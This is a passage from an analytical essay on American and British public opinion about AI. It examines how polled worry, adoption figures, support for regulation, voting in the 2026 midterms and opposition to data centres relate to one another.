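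Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period and shows a less steady trend. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The fall up to 2025 fits the claim that opposition fades as people use a technology, but the rise in 2026 reversed almost all of it. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup also let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52 percent did in 2026.

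British opinion has moved in the same direction, though not as far. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38 to 34 percent. The 2026 survey covered 2,055 people, so changes of 4 points are only just larger than chance could produce. Use rose over part of the same period. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36.4 percent of working-age Britons used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in the first half of 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the figure at 42.2 percent for the first quarter of 2026.

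The widest comparison comes from a team led by Melbourne Business School, which surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and again about two years later. *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. But trust in AI tended to fall, more people were worried, and fewer thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

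A forecast of adoption based on these attitudes would have got the direction wrong. The same figures are also some evidence against the claim that people stop opposing a technology once it helps them. Use has grown rapidly for several years, but opposition has not fallen in either country, and on Quinnipiac's question it has grown from a minority to a majority.

The national totals cannot show whether using AI made people more worried. Melbourne Business School suggests that greater exposure has made people more aware of AI's limitations as well as its benefits. People who do not use AI may also have turned against it faster than users did. AI systems were also much weaker in 2023 than in 2026, so people who answered the same question in those years may not have been judging the same thing. Fear for jobs grew especially fast. Seventy percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in 2026 that AI would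 reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

### Counting the users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026).

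The two totals cannot be added together, because many people use both products and one count is monthly while the other is weekly. Both companies also benefit from reporting large numbers. Still, an independent estimate is of a similar order of magnitude. Microsoft calculates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly 940 million of the about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64.

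Microsoft, also an AI company, bases its estimate on anonymous usage data from its own products rather than on what people say about themselves. It then adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out AI features inside other software, that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that some countries are given a regional average because they have too little data.

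The user counts are global, but most of the polls that show growing worry are American or British. Estimates of the share of Americans who use AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports 49 percent, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40 percent of whom thought AI would hurt society. A Brookings survey asked about personal use, and YouGov and Social Europe give weekly figures. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who talked to a chatbot over repeated sessions, cites a survey of daily use.

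| What counts as use in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Any use of AI tools, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 69% of adults |
| Personal use of generative AI (Brookings) | 57% of respondents |
| Use of chatbots, February 2026 (The Next Web) | 49% of adults |
| Weekly use of a chatbot (Social Europe) | 47% |
| Weekly use of AI in personal life (YouGov) | 41% of men, 33% of women |
| Estimated use from Microsoft's data, early 2026 (Microsoft) | 31% of people aged 15 to 64 |
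| Daily use of AI (*Tailored to you*) | about 25% of adults |

Most of these figures can be true at once, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts as a user in the first row but not in the last. The British figures are harder to reconcile. Social Europe reports that 37 percent of Britons use chatbots weekly, while *Tailored to you* cites a survey in which more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. Daily users are also weekly users, so the two surveys must have defined AI differently or reached different kinds of people.

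One likely reason is that companies have built AI into products people already had. The Next Web (2026) reports that many Americans use products with AI features, such as smartwatches (37 percent) and smart speakers (35 percent), without thinking of them as AI tools. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 61 percent of people who used language models, the systems behind chatbots, had used one inside a social media platform. It warns that its count of users is probably too low, because others may have used such features unknowingly. People who use AI without knowing it reveal no preference about it, like the European shoppers who bought modified cooking oil by mistake.

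People also misremember how they use chatbots, even when they know they are using one. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their chatbot use and then handed over their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most common kind of use. Participants tended to understate how often they asked subjective personal questions, perhaps because they found it embarrassing or did not think of it as a category. After seeing the analysis, 19 participants said they intended to ask fewer such questions.

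Surveys can also overstate use. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot that recorded every query, and more of them reported using AI than the records showed. Some may have used other AI tools, which the records would not include. People counted as users may also use a chatbot very little. In a month, the median teacher sent the chatbot three queries, while the most active tenth used it on at least five days and sent at least 21 queries.

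### Excited countries tend to use AI less

If attitudes drove adoption, people in countries that are enthusiastic about AI would use it more. For its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether AI products and services make them excited or nervous. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Excitement about AI in the Ipsos answers has a correlation of about −0.59 with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the second half of 2025, meaning that people in more excited countries tended to use AI less. At that correlation, a country with above-median excitement would have below-median use about seven times in ten. Nervousness and use correlate at about +0.3, so more nervous countries tended to use AI slightly more, but with only 32 countries, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

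People in rich countries tend to be both less excited and better connected, so the comparison does not show that excitement puts people off. Among the 20 high-income countries, the correlation between excitement and use is close to zero, which gives no sign that excitement helps predict use when incomes are roughly equal. A moderate relation in either direction could still exist, since chance alone can shift a correlation among 20 countries by about 0.4.

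Thailand and Turkey fit the overall pattern. Microsoft cites research that found strongly positive views of AI in both countries, but Microsoft estimates that only 10.7 percent of working-age Thais and 14.6 percent of working-age Turks used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 44.6 percent in Ireland. The United Arab Emirates is an exception, with high trust in AI (about 67 percent) and the highest use in the world (64 percent). Trust was about 32 percent in the United States and Western Europe, but use varied widely. For example, it was 28 percent among working-age Americans and 44 percent among the French.

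Internet access explains part of the difference in generative AI use between rich and poor countries. In Microsoft's early 2026 data, 27.5 percent of people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South, a gap of 12 points. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Among people who are online, use is roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, a gap of about 7 points before rounding. Differences in reliable electricity, digital skills and how well the software handles local languages probably explain some of the rest.

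Use can grow quickly when the product improves, as it did in South Korea. The share of working-age South Koreans using generative AI rose from 25.9 percent in early 2025 to 37.1 percent a year later. Microsoft credits national policy, much better performance in Korean, and a craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. On a Korean university entrance test, one of OpenAI's early models scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Koreans surveyed about their attitudes in 2024 could not have foreseen the Ghibli craze, and would have had trouble foreseeing the test scores.

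The ranking of countries depends heavily on how researchers measure use. Microsoft's estimates put France well ahead of the United States. In YouGov's figures, 32 percent of French men and 21 percent of French women use AI weekly in their personal lives, both lower than among Americans. The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France* reports a French survey in which 48 percent had used an AI tool at least once in 2025, and also describes France as behind the United States. Whether a forecast looks right could therefore depend on which measure is used.

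The relation between attitudes and use even reverses when use is self-reported. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies both trust AI more and use it more than people in advanced ones. In emerging economies, 72 percent of employees use it regularly at work, compared with 49 percent in advanced economies. But international surveys of this kind often miss people in poorer countries who are offline or live outside cities, and a survey of employees leaves out everyone without a job. Microsoft's estimates cover the whole working-age population, including the many people who are unable to use a chatbot. The Melbourne results may therefore describe workers with internet access fairly well but not their countries as a whole.

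National averages also combine people with different attitudes to science. *Conditional Values* (2026) analysed World Values Survey data from 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Asking people whether AI is good for humanity therefore partly measures their outlook on science, which they may have formed long before they encountered a chatbot.

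### What predicts who takes it up

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether individuals' attitudes predict their behavior. The ideal study would record people's attitudes and later check computer logs to see who used AI. Most research on AI adoption instead relies on people's own reports of their use, often collected in the same questionnaire as their attitudes.

*Beyond Acceptance* comes closer to the ideal. It combines surveys from six European countries with Finnish data that follow people over time, and finds that positive attitudes towards AI significantly predict adoption of generative AI. This is evidence that attitudes are relevant. But earlier use of smart technologies also predicted adoption, and some people may have liked AI because they had already found such products useful. A statistically significant relation can also be weak, as it often was in older research on attitudes.

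The most informative study of behaviour, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), used records of what American households did online before and after ChatGPT appeared, not survey answers. How much of their browsing time households had previously spent on websites for tasks ChatGPT can also do predicted a substantial share of the differences in who later took it up. The records cover only home computers, so they exclude browsing on phones and at work. But opinions about ChatGPT could not have affected browsing in 2021, because it did not exist yet.

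People thus seem to start using chatbots largely because they have tasks for them. *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis* similarly found from questionnaires that people use chatbots mainly because they are useful, and that other people's opinions have little influence on their attitudes to chatbots.

General worry about AI is also a poor predictor of which social groups use it. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart. Use was more common among people who work in analytical occupations, have good internet skills, are open to new experiences or lean towards the Democratic Party. These gaps showed no sign of closing, and many seemed to be widening. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared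 with 28 percent of Republicans, and Democrats were also less excited about it. Democrats may use AI more because of their education and jobs.

Attitudes and use match more closely when the results are split by gender. Social Europe reports that men were more positive about AI than women in every country surveyed, and YouGov found more weekly users among men in all six countries for which it gives figures.

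Age separates two kinds of attitude. The table shows Quinnipiac's results by generation, from Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) to the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945).

| | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers | Silent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know a good amount or a great deal about AI | 64% | 52% | 47% | 29% | 11% |
| Trust its information most or almost all of the time | 26% | 25% | 21% | 15% | 6% |
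| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 35% | 41% | 36% | 34% | 20% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 72% |

Younger people use AI more in most surveys, and they also trust its answers more. Concern and excitement are about the same from Gen Z to the baby boomers, although millennials are slightly more excited. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's view that an attitude predicts an act better when the two closely match, because trusting a chatbot's information is closer to the decision to ask it something than a general feeling about AI is. The direction of cause is uncertain, because frequent users may learn when to trust chatbots.

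Regular use seems to change how people feel about the chatbot they use. In *Tailored to you*, people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, whichever version they had. Someone can grow attached to a chatbot and still fear what AI will do to the country.

### Access and pressure at work

Giving people access to a product raises use, but many still don't use it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms gave randomly chosen employees Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and did not require them to use it for particular tasks. Computer logs recorded 55 percent using it in the peak week, soon after they received it. In the last two months, about 37 percent used it in a given week, and 10 percent never used it.

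The firms may have chosen especially keen employees. If so, use would be lower among ordinary staff. The study also covers an early version of Copilot, and employees who ignored it may have preferred another chatbot. Even so, counting Copilot licences would have greatly overstated how many employees used the tool each week.

National statistics on AI use can also differ depending on whether firms or workers answer. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares what European firms said about AI in 2024 with what workers said. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but the share of workers who reported using generative AI was only about half as large in Slovenia. In some industries in other countries, many workers reported using AI but few firms did, probably because employees had started using chatbots on their own. The survey of firms also covered a wider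 range of AI technologies.

Workplace use is also weak evidence of preference because some people feel they have no choice. Half of the employees in the Melbourne research said they would be left behind if they did not use AI. This is consistent with the finding that other people's opinions matter little, since a worker may not care whether colleagues approve of chatbots but still worry that colleagues who use them will finish their reports sooner.

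Employers' instructions cannot explain most of this use. Seventy percent of employees who use AI at work use free public tools such as ChatGPT, and only 42 percent use tools their employer provides. Many want the help, even if they also feel pressure from competition. Employees trained in AI are more likely to use it and to report benefits, though employers may train the staff who already use it most.

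### People who hide their use, limit it or refuse

Almost half of the employees in the Melbourne research admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot. More than half had avoided revealing that they used AI for work and presented its output as their own. Among students, 83 percent used AI regularly in their studies, and a majority had broken rules or guidelines or relied on it too heavily.

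Young adults also use AI heavily but increasingly dislike it. Gallup reports that, in its research with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, Generation Z became more negative about AI despite having taken it up. Some students may use it because everyone else on their course does. Even where AI is banned, researchers cannot assume that people avoid it, because some may ignore the ban and those who do have a reason to lie to pollsters.

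In the King's College London survey, 42 percent of British adults said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who are positive about it. The most common reasons were privacy and security (29 percent) and a preference for their present way of working (22 percent). *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Generation Z is both more likely to use AI regularly and more likely to limit its use. Its members are overwhelmingly confident that they can use AI, so the limits do not come from a lack of skill.

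Worry may therefore affect how much people use AI and what they use it for, even when it does not stop them. A count of everyone who has used a chatbot would not show this. Use in the United States is consistent with some caution. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51 percent had used AI for research, 20 percent for medical advice, 15 percent for personal advice and 5 percent for companionship. The Pew survey found nearly the same figure for companionship, 4 percent. But it may be that fewer people want a chatbot's company than want to look something up. Only a study of actual use before and after people become worried could separate the two explanations.

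Usage figures include some people who encountered AI because a search engine or an office program put it in front of them. Seventy percent of people in the British survey thought it would be hard or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

Organised boycotts have had no visible effect on the total number of users. Euronews (2026) names "QuitGPT" as one of the anti-AI movements that had started to form by May 2026, but OpenAI's weekly users grew by about half between October 2025 and September 2026. Many people could still have left without it showing, since a million people giving up ChatGPT would have lowered the total by less than 0.1 percent, too little to notice in a rounded figure. People who cancel a ChatGPT subscription may also switch to another company's chatbot, so a boycott can hurt OpenAI without reducing the use of AI.

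### Which questions forecast use

Answers to common poll questions about whether AI is good for society, will eliminate jobs or makes people nervous are poor predictors of adoption. In the United States and Britain, the answers became more negative as use grew. Among countries with similar incomes, they have little relation to use. In the European data, individuals with more positive attitudes are more likely to adopt AI, but this relationship can reverse between groups, as it does between Democrats and Republicans.

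Surveys would better forecast how many people will use chatbots next year if they asked people what they already use, which of their tasks a chatbot could do, and whether they have a good connection and software that works in their language. A question about intention should name the act and the period, such as whether the person plans to use a chatbot for work at least once a week over the next three months. KFF's similarly specific question about Covid-19 vaccines worked well for people who gave a definite answer. AI use is harder to forecast because the product can change within those three months and people remember their own use badly. A good study would check the answers against usage logs, with the users' consent.

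The weak link between worry and use also limits what Andreessen can infer from the download figures. Worried people may keep using chatbots, so a billion users don't show that the worry is insincere. At least a third of American users expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives.

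## How firm public support for restraining AI is

When pollsters ask Americans what companies and the government should do about AI, large majorities choose some form of restraint. Pollsters ask this separately because people can worry about AI without wanting a law to limit it. Support for restraint would be weak if it disappeared when pollsters changed the question, if it didn't affect how people voted, or if people gave it up once they used AI or expected to benefit from it.

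### What Americans say they want

In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew had found almost the same share saying too fast, 63 percent, in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The 16 percent who told Pew they were not sure seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace right or too slow.

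The complaint "too fast" does not commit anyone to a policy. When Quinnipiac University asked that same September about a policy and named a drawback, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said too much.

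The result that drew the most attention from the September Quinnipiac poll was that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", so this doesn't mean that 73 percent expect it to happen. In an October poll about the size of the risk, 33 percent said there was a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

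*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, excluding opt-in panels, which anyone can join. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of the gap depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac, which offered none in March 2026, found 55 percent negative and 34 percent positive, while Gallup, which offered one, found 39 percent negative and 9 percent positive. The questions differed slightly, but the middle answer seems to have attracted about three quarters of the people with a positive view and less than a third of those with a negative one. If early opposition to AI were shallow, as Bailey and Andreessen suggest, negative answers should have shrunk more than positive ones.

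Opinions about AI partly follow party politics. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online in July and August 2026. Between late 2024 and the survey, as the presidency passed to a Republican, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Yet 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Rutgers did not use a random sample, but Annenberg did, and it found that 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Although President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", 54 percent of Republicans still told AP-NORC in late September that AI was developing too fast.

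### Slowing down or stopping

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 percent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development.

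A year later Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Support for a halt varies between polls from less than a third to a majority, probably because many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when the poll offers one.

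The institute's survey also let people support several approaches at once. At least 37 percent (73 + 64 − 100) supported both the pause and slow development, which is consistent if the pause comes first. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the account by the polling firm, Bryson Gillette, reports that 52 percent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both, which is harder to reconcile. People often agree with whatever option a survey offers, which inflates support for all of them.

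The survey also gave people information that may have alarmed them. Before asking about superhuman AI, it told them that many researchers think such AI could arrive within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, a timetable few people would have had in mind beforehand. It also told them that supporters expect enormous benefits, which gave the description some balance.

Poll questions that force a choice prevent people from agreeing with everything. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, and it chose the alternatives. Demand Progress, which also favours regulation, found in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) that 76 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. These results would deserve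 little weight alone, but Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, found even more support for safety standards.

### Stem cells, China and the wording of questions

American polls on embryonic stem cell research show how badly wording can mislead. In June 2001, while President George W. Bush was deciding whether to fund the research, a poll for the Catholic bishops used a question that described researchers destroying live embryos and mentioned tax dollars. Seventy percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour. The question in an ABC News and Beliefnet poll the same month mentioned that fertility clinics discard spare embryos and that the research might lead to treatments, though it also included the moral objection. In that poll, 58 percent were in favour and 30 percent opposed, so both sides could claim majority support.

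The reason was that most people had been responding to what the pollster had just told them. A few weeks later, Gallup let people say that they did not know enough to have a view on federal funding, and 57 percent chose that answer.

If opinion on restraining AI were as unformed as opinion on stem cells, mentioning a rival country or a useful product should reverse the majority. The usual argument against slowing down is that China would get ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News put this argument to registered voters in December 2025. About 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters saw a reason for each side, so the question was fairer than those in the two stem-cell polls.

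AP-NORC's respondents also gave competition with China a much lower priority than safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said it of competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

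Most people want some restraint on AI in every version of the question, though the wording changes how strict a restraint they choose. In this respect, AI is unlike stem cells in 2001. These comparisons are rough because the polls differ in date and sample as well as wording. A pollster could isolate the effect of mentioning China by including it in the question for a random half of the sample.

Individuals' opinions on AI also seem fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in the summer. Their views of how AI would affect the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, close to the 0.66 for their reports of how often they used AI. Annenberg did not publish this correlation for the question on regulation.

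### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

In late September, 71 percent of registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This is easy to say in a poll, where voters don't have to give up a candidate they like for other reasons.

Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran in early summer. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, fewer than one in ten named it. The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone may fear AI greatly and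 still vote on grocery prices, because they think a member of Congress can do something about prices or because no candidate offers a plan for AI.

Polls from the November election fit this. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including immigration and health care.

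It was also unclear which party a worried voter should choose. Quinnipiac found that 42 percent of voters trusted Democrats to handle AI better and 29 percent trusted Republicans. AP-NORC interviewed adults in almost the same week and found that 23 percent trusted Democrats, 21 percent trusted Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. In Quinnipiac's poll, voters had to volunteer that there was no difference between the parties, and 13 percent did. Many of the voters behind the Democrats' lead in that poll therefore had little faith in either party.

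Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, mattered more in the 2026 midterms than AI in general. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them helped shape key races, as Democrats won control of Congress. People can see a data centre from the road and may blame it for their electricity bill, and local candidates can promise to stop it.

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million and finds that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the AI committees lost their largest general-election bet in that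 state, and most of the Republicans they supported lost.

The defeats of candidates who took AI money are weak evidence that voters punished them for taking it. Republicans did badly in general that year, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. The committees also avoided most close contests. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

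One primary result points the other way. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state bill to regulate AI, lost a congressional primary to Micah Lasher in June in a very Democratic Manhattan district. The two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42 percent of all their spending on primaries. Some of that money supported him, since Public First favours regulation. A single primary with several candidates cannot show what voters thought of AI regulation, but writing an AI bill was not enough for Bores to win.

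The AI industry is spending money to influence policy rather than waiting for public opinion to improve. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes their committees changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Andreessen may still expect everyone to be glad of AI eventually, but he would have reason to fight laws passed before then because they could do lasting damage to the companies.

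### What users want from the law

Annenberg's survey is the best evidence on whether people who use AI want less restraint. It grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month: not at all (non-users), a few times at most (light users), or many times or almost every day (heavy users).

| June–July 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
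| AI will affect the country badly over 10 years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will affect the country well over 10 years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users of AI expect much better things from it than non-users do, but they want nearly as much regulation and are the least likely to say there is too much. The share who want more regulation is 8 points lower among heavy users than among non-users, but groups of this size can differ by about 9 points by chance, so the gap may not be real. Even if it is real and using AI causes all of it, the share of Americans who say the government has done too little would fall from 68 percent to 63 percent if everyone became a heavy user.

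Heavy users of AI think better of it than other people do, as the claim that opposition fades with benefit predicts, although people who expected good things of AI were also more likely to take it up. But their views on what the government should do differ little from other people's, which weakens the claim. Someone can like AI and still want the government to restrain it, because relying on a chatbot is an extra reason to want it to be safe. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* cites a similar result from Annenberg's research. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

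The Rutgers survey also found that 48 percent of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Some of these daily users may have had little choice, as 31 percent of employed adults said their job required AI. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) found a larger gap in expectations about AI's effect on society. Among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62 percent expected the effect to be entirely or mostly bad, compared with 47 percent of all adults.

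How often people use AI makes more difference to their support for the strictest and loosest policies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular approaches among people who had never used AI tools or had tried them once or twice, but not among people who used them at least monthly. Thirty-nine percent of daily users supported unrestricted development, although three kinds of regulation had more support among them. Frequent users seem willing to have companies regulated but less willing to have development stop. They resemble the smokers who fought taxes and bans on smoking, since a halt might deny AI users better products, while a safety test would inconvenience them little.

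People chose for themselves whether to use AI, as Waymo's riders chose to ride, so these comparisons cannot show how using AI affects opinion. Annenberg interviewed the same people twice but reports its results by how much they used AI at each interview, without separating those who had just started. The overall figures give no sign that use affects opinion on regulation. Between the two interviews, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share who wanted more regulation hardly changed.

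Researchers could get a clearer answer by running a trial like the one that gave Copilot to randomly chosen employees and also asking everyone in the trial what the law should require of AI companies.

### Cures, income and the risk of catastrophe

Today's chatbots have given users fairly modest benefits, such as writing reports faster. Some AI companies promise cures for diseases and great wealth, and benefits that large might change more minds.

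Most Americans have not expected to gain from AI. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 24 percent thought it would benefit them personally and 43 percent thought it would harm them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports answers to a different question, about the next 20 years. Twenty-three percent expected AI to affect them positively and 31 percent negatively, while most of the rest expected equal positive and negative effects or were not sure.

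These figures are consistent with the claim that opposition falls when people benefit. Only a quarter of the public expects to benefit from AI, so the claim gives no reason for opposition to have fallen yet, and it could still fall if AI turns out to help most people. But they undermine the idea that opponents are ignoring a benefit they privately enjoy. Many opponents expect AI to leave them worse off, for example through losing their jobs, and if they are right, their opposition should grow.

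The ABC News poll suggests that personal benefit alone may not be enough to win people over to AI. Fifty percent of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49 percent said it was bad. But 57 percent said it was bad for society, so at least 7 percent of adults think AI is good for them and bad for society. The poll had no middle answer, which helps explain why so many more people saw a personal benefit than in Pew's surveys.

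Many people want AI restrained but also value the cures it might produce. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 70 percent said the same of faster economic growth. Sixty-four percent also wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI, so at least 47 percent of adults both wanted a pause and considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. In Annenberg's February and March interviews, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research and 65 percent wanted more regulation, so at least 22 percent held both views. Neither survey made people choose between medical benefits and restrictions on AI.

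The choice depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose AI would end all deaths from cancer but carried a one-off chance *p* of killing everyone. If *N* is the population and *d* the number of people who die of cancer each year, the cure makes up for the expected deaths after

$$T = \frac{pN}{d} \text{ years}$$

The United States has about 340 million people and roughly 610,000 cancer deaths a year. If the cure came with a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction, it would save enough Americans to make up for the expected American deaths in about seven months. At a risk of 1 in 100, this would take between five and six years, and at 1 in 10, about 56 years. The calculation leaves out future generations and everyone abroad, and many people would refuse any gamble with human extinction. Still, the wide range shows why someone's answer about "risks" in general is a poor guide to what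 they would accept.

A good experiment would therefore present each person with a randomly chosen benefit, such as a cure for cancer or an extra $10,000 a year, and a randomly chosen chance of catastrophe, then ask whether development should go ahead. None of the polls described here does this, so they don't show how many people a cure or extra income would win over. Even a well-designed experiment would suffer from hypothetical bias, as the survey in Wolfenschiessen did.

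### Data centres and state laws

Of the public's views on restraining AI, opposition to data centres has had the clearest effects. In Annenberg's survey, the share of Americans who opposed building them in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. The people interviewed both times shifted by about the same amount, so the rise came from people changing their minds. Opposition among heavy AI users rose from 48 to 60 percent.

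RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points, and the next $45 by only 11. Some people may object to paying anything for a company's computers, much as the size of the payment offered for hosting a nuclear waste site made no difference to the villagers of Wolfenschiessen.

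Local governments have acted on the opposition. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre project. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. The same month St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres. In December the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected another project. In Georgia, voters elected two Democrats in November to the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, by more than 20 points each, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue.

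These decisions are real restraints, and people went to meetings and polling stations to get them. But they are weaker evidence that people want to restrain AI itself. In a March Quinnipiac poll reported by The Star, people who opposed a local data centre mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. A resident with those concerns might not mind if the company built the data centre in another state.

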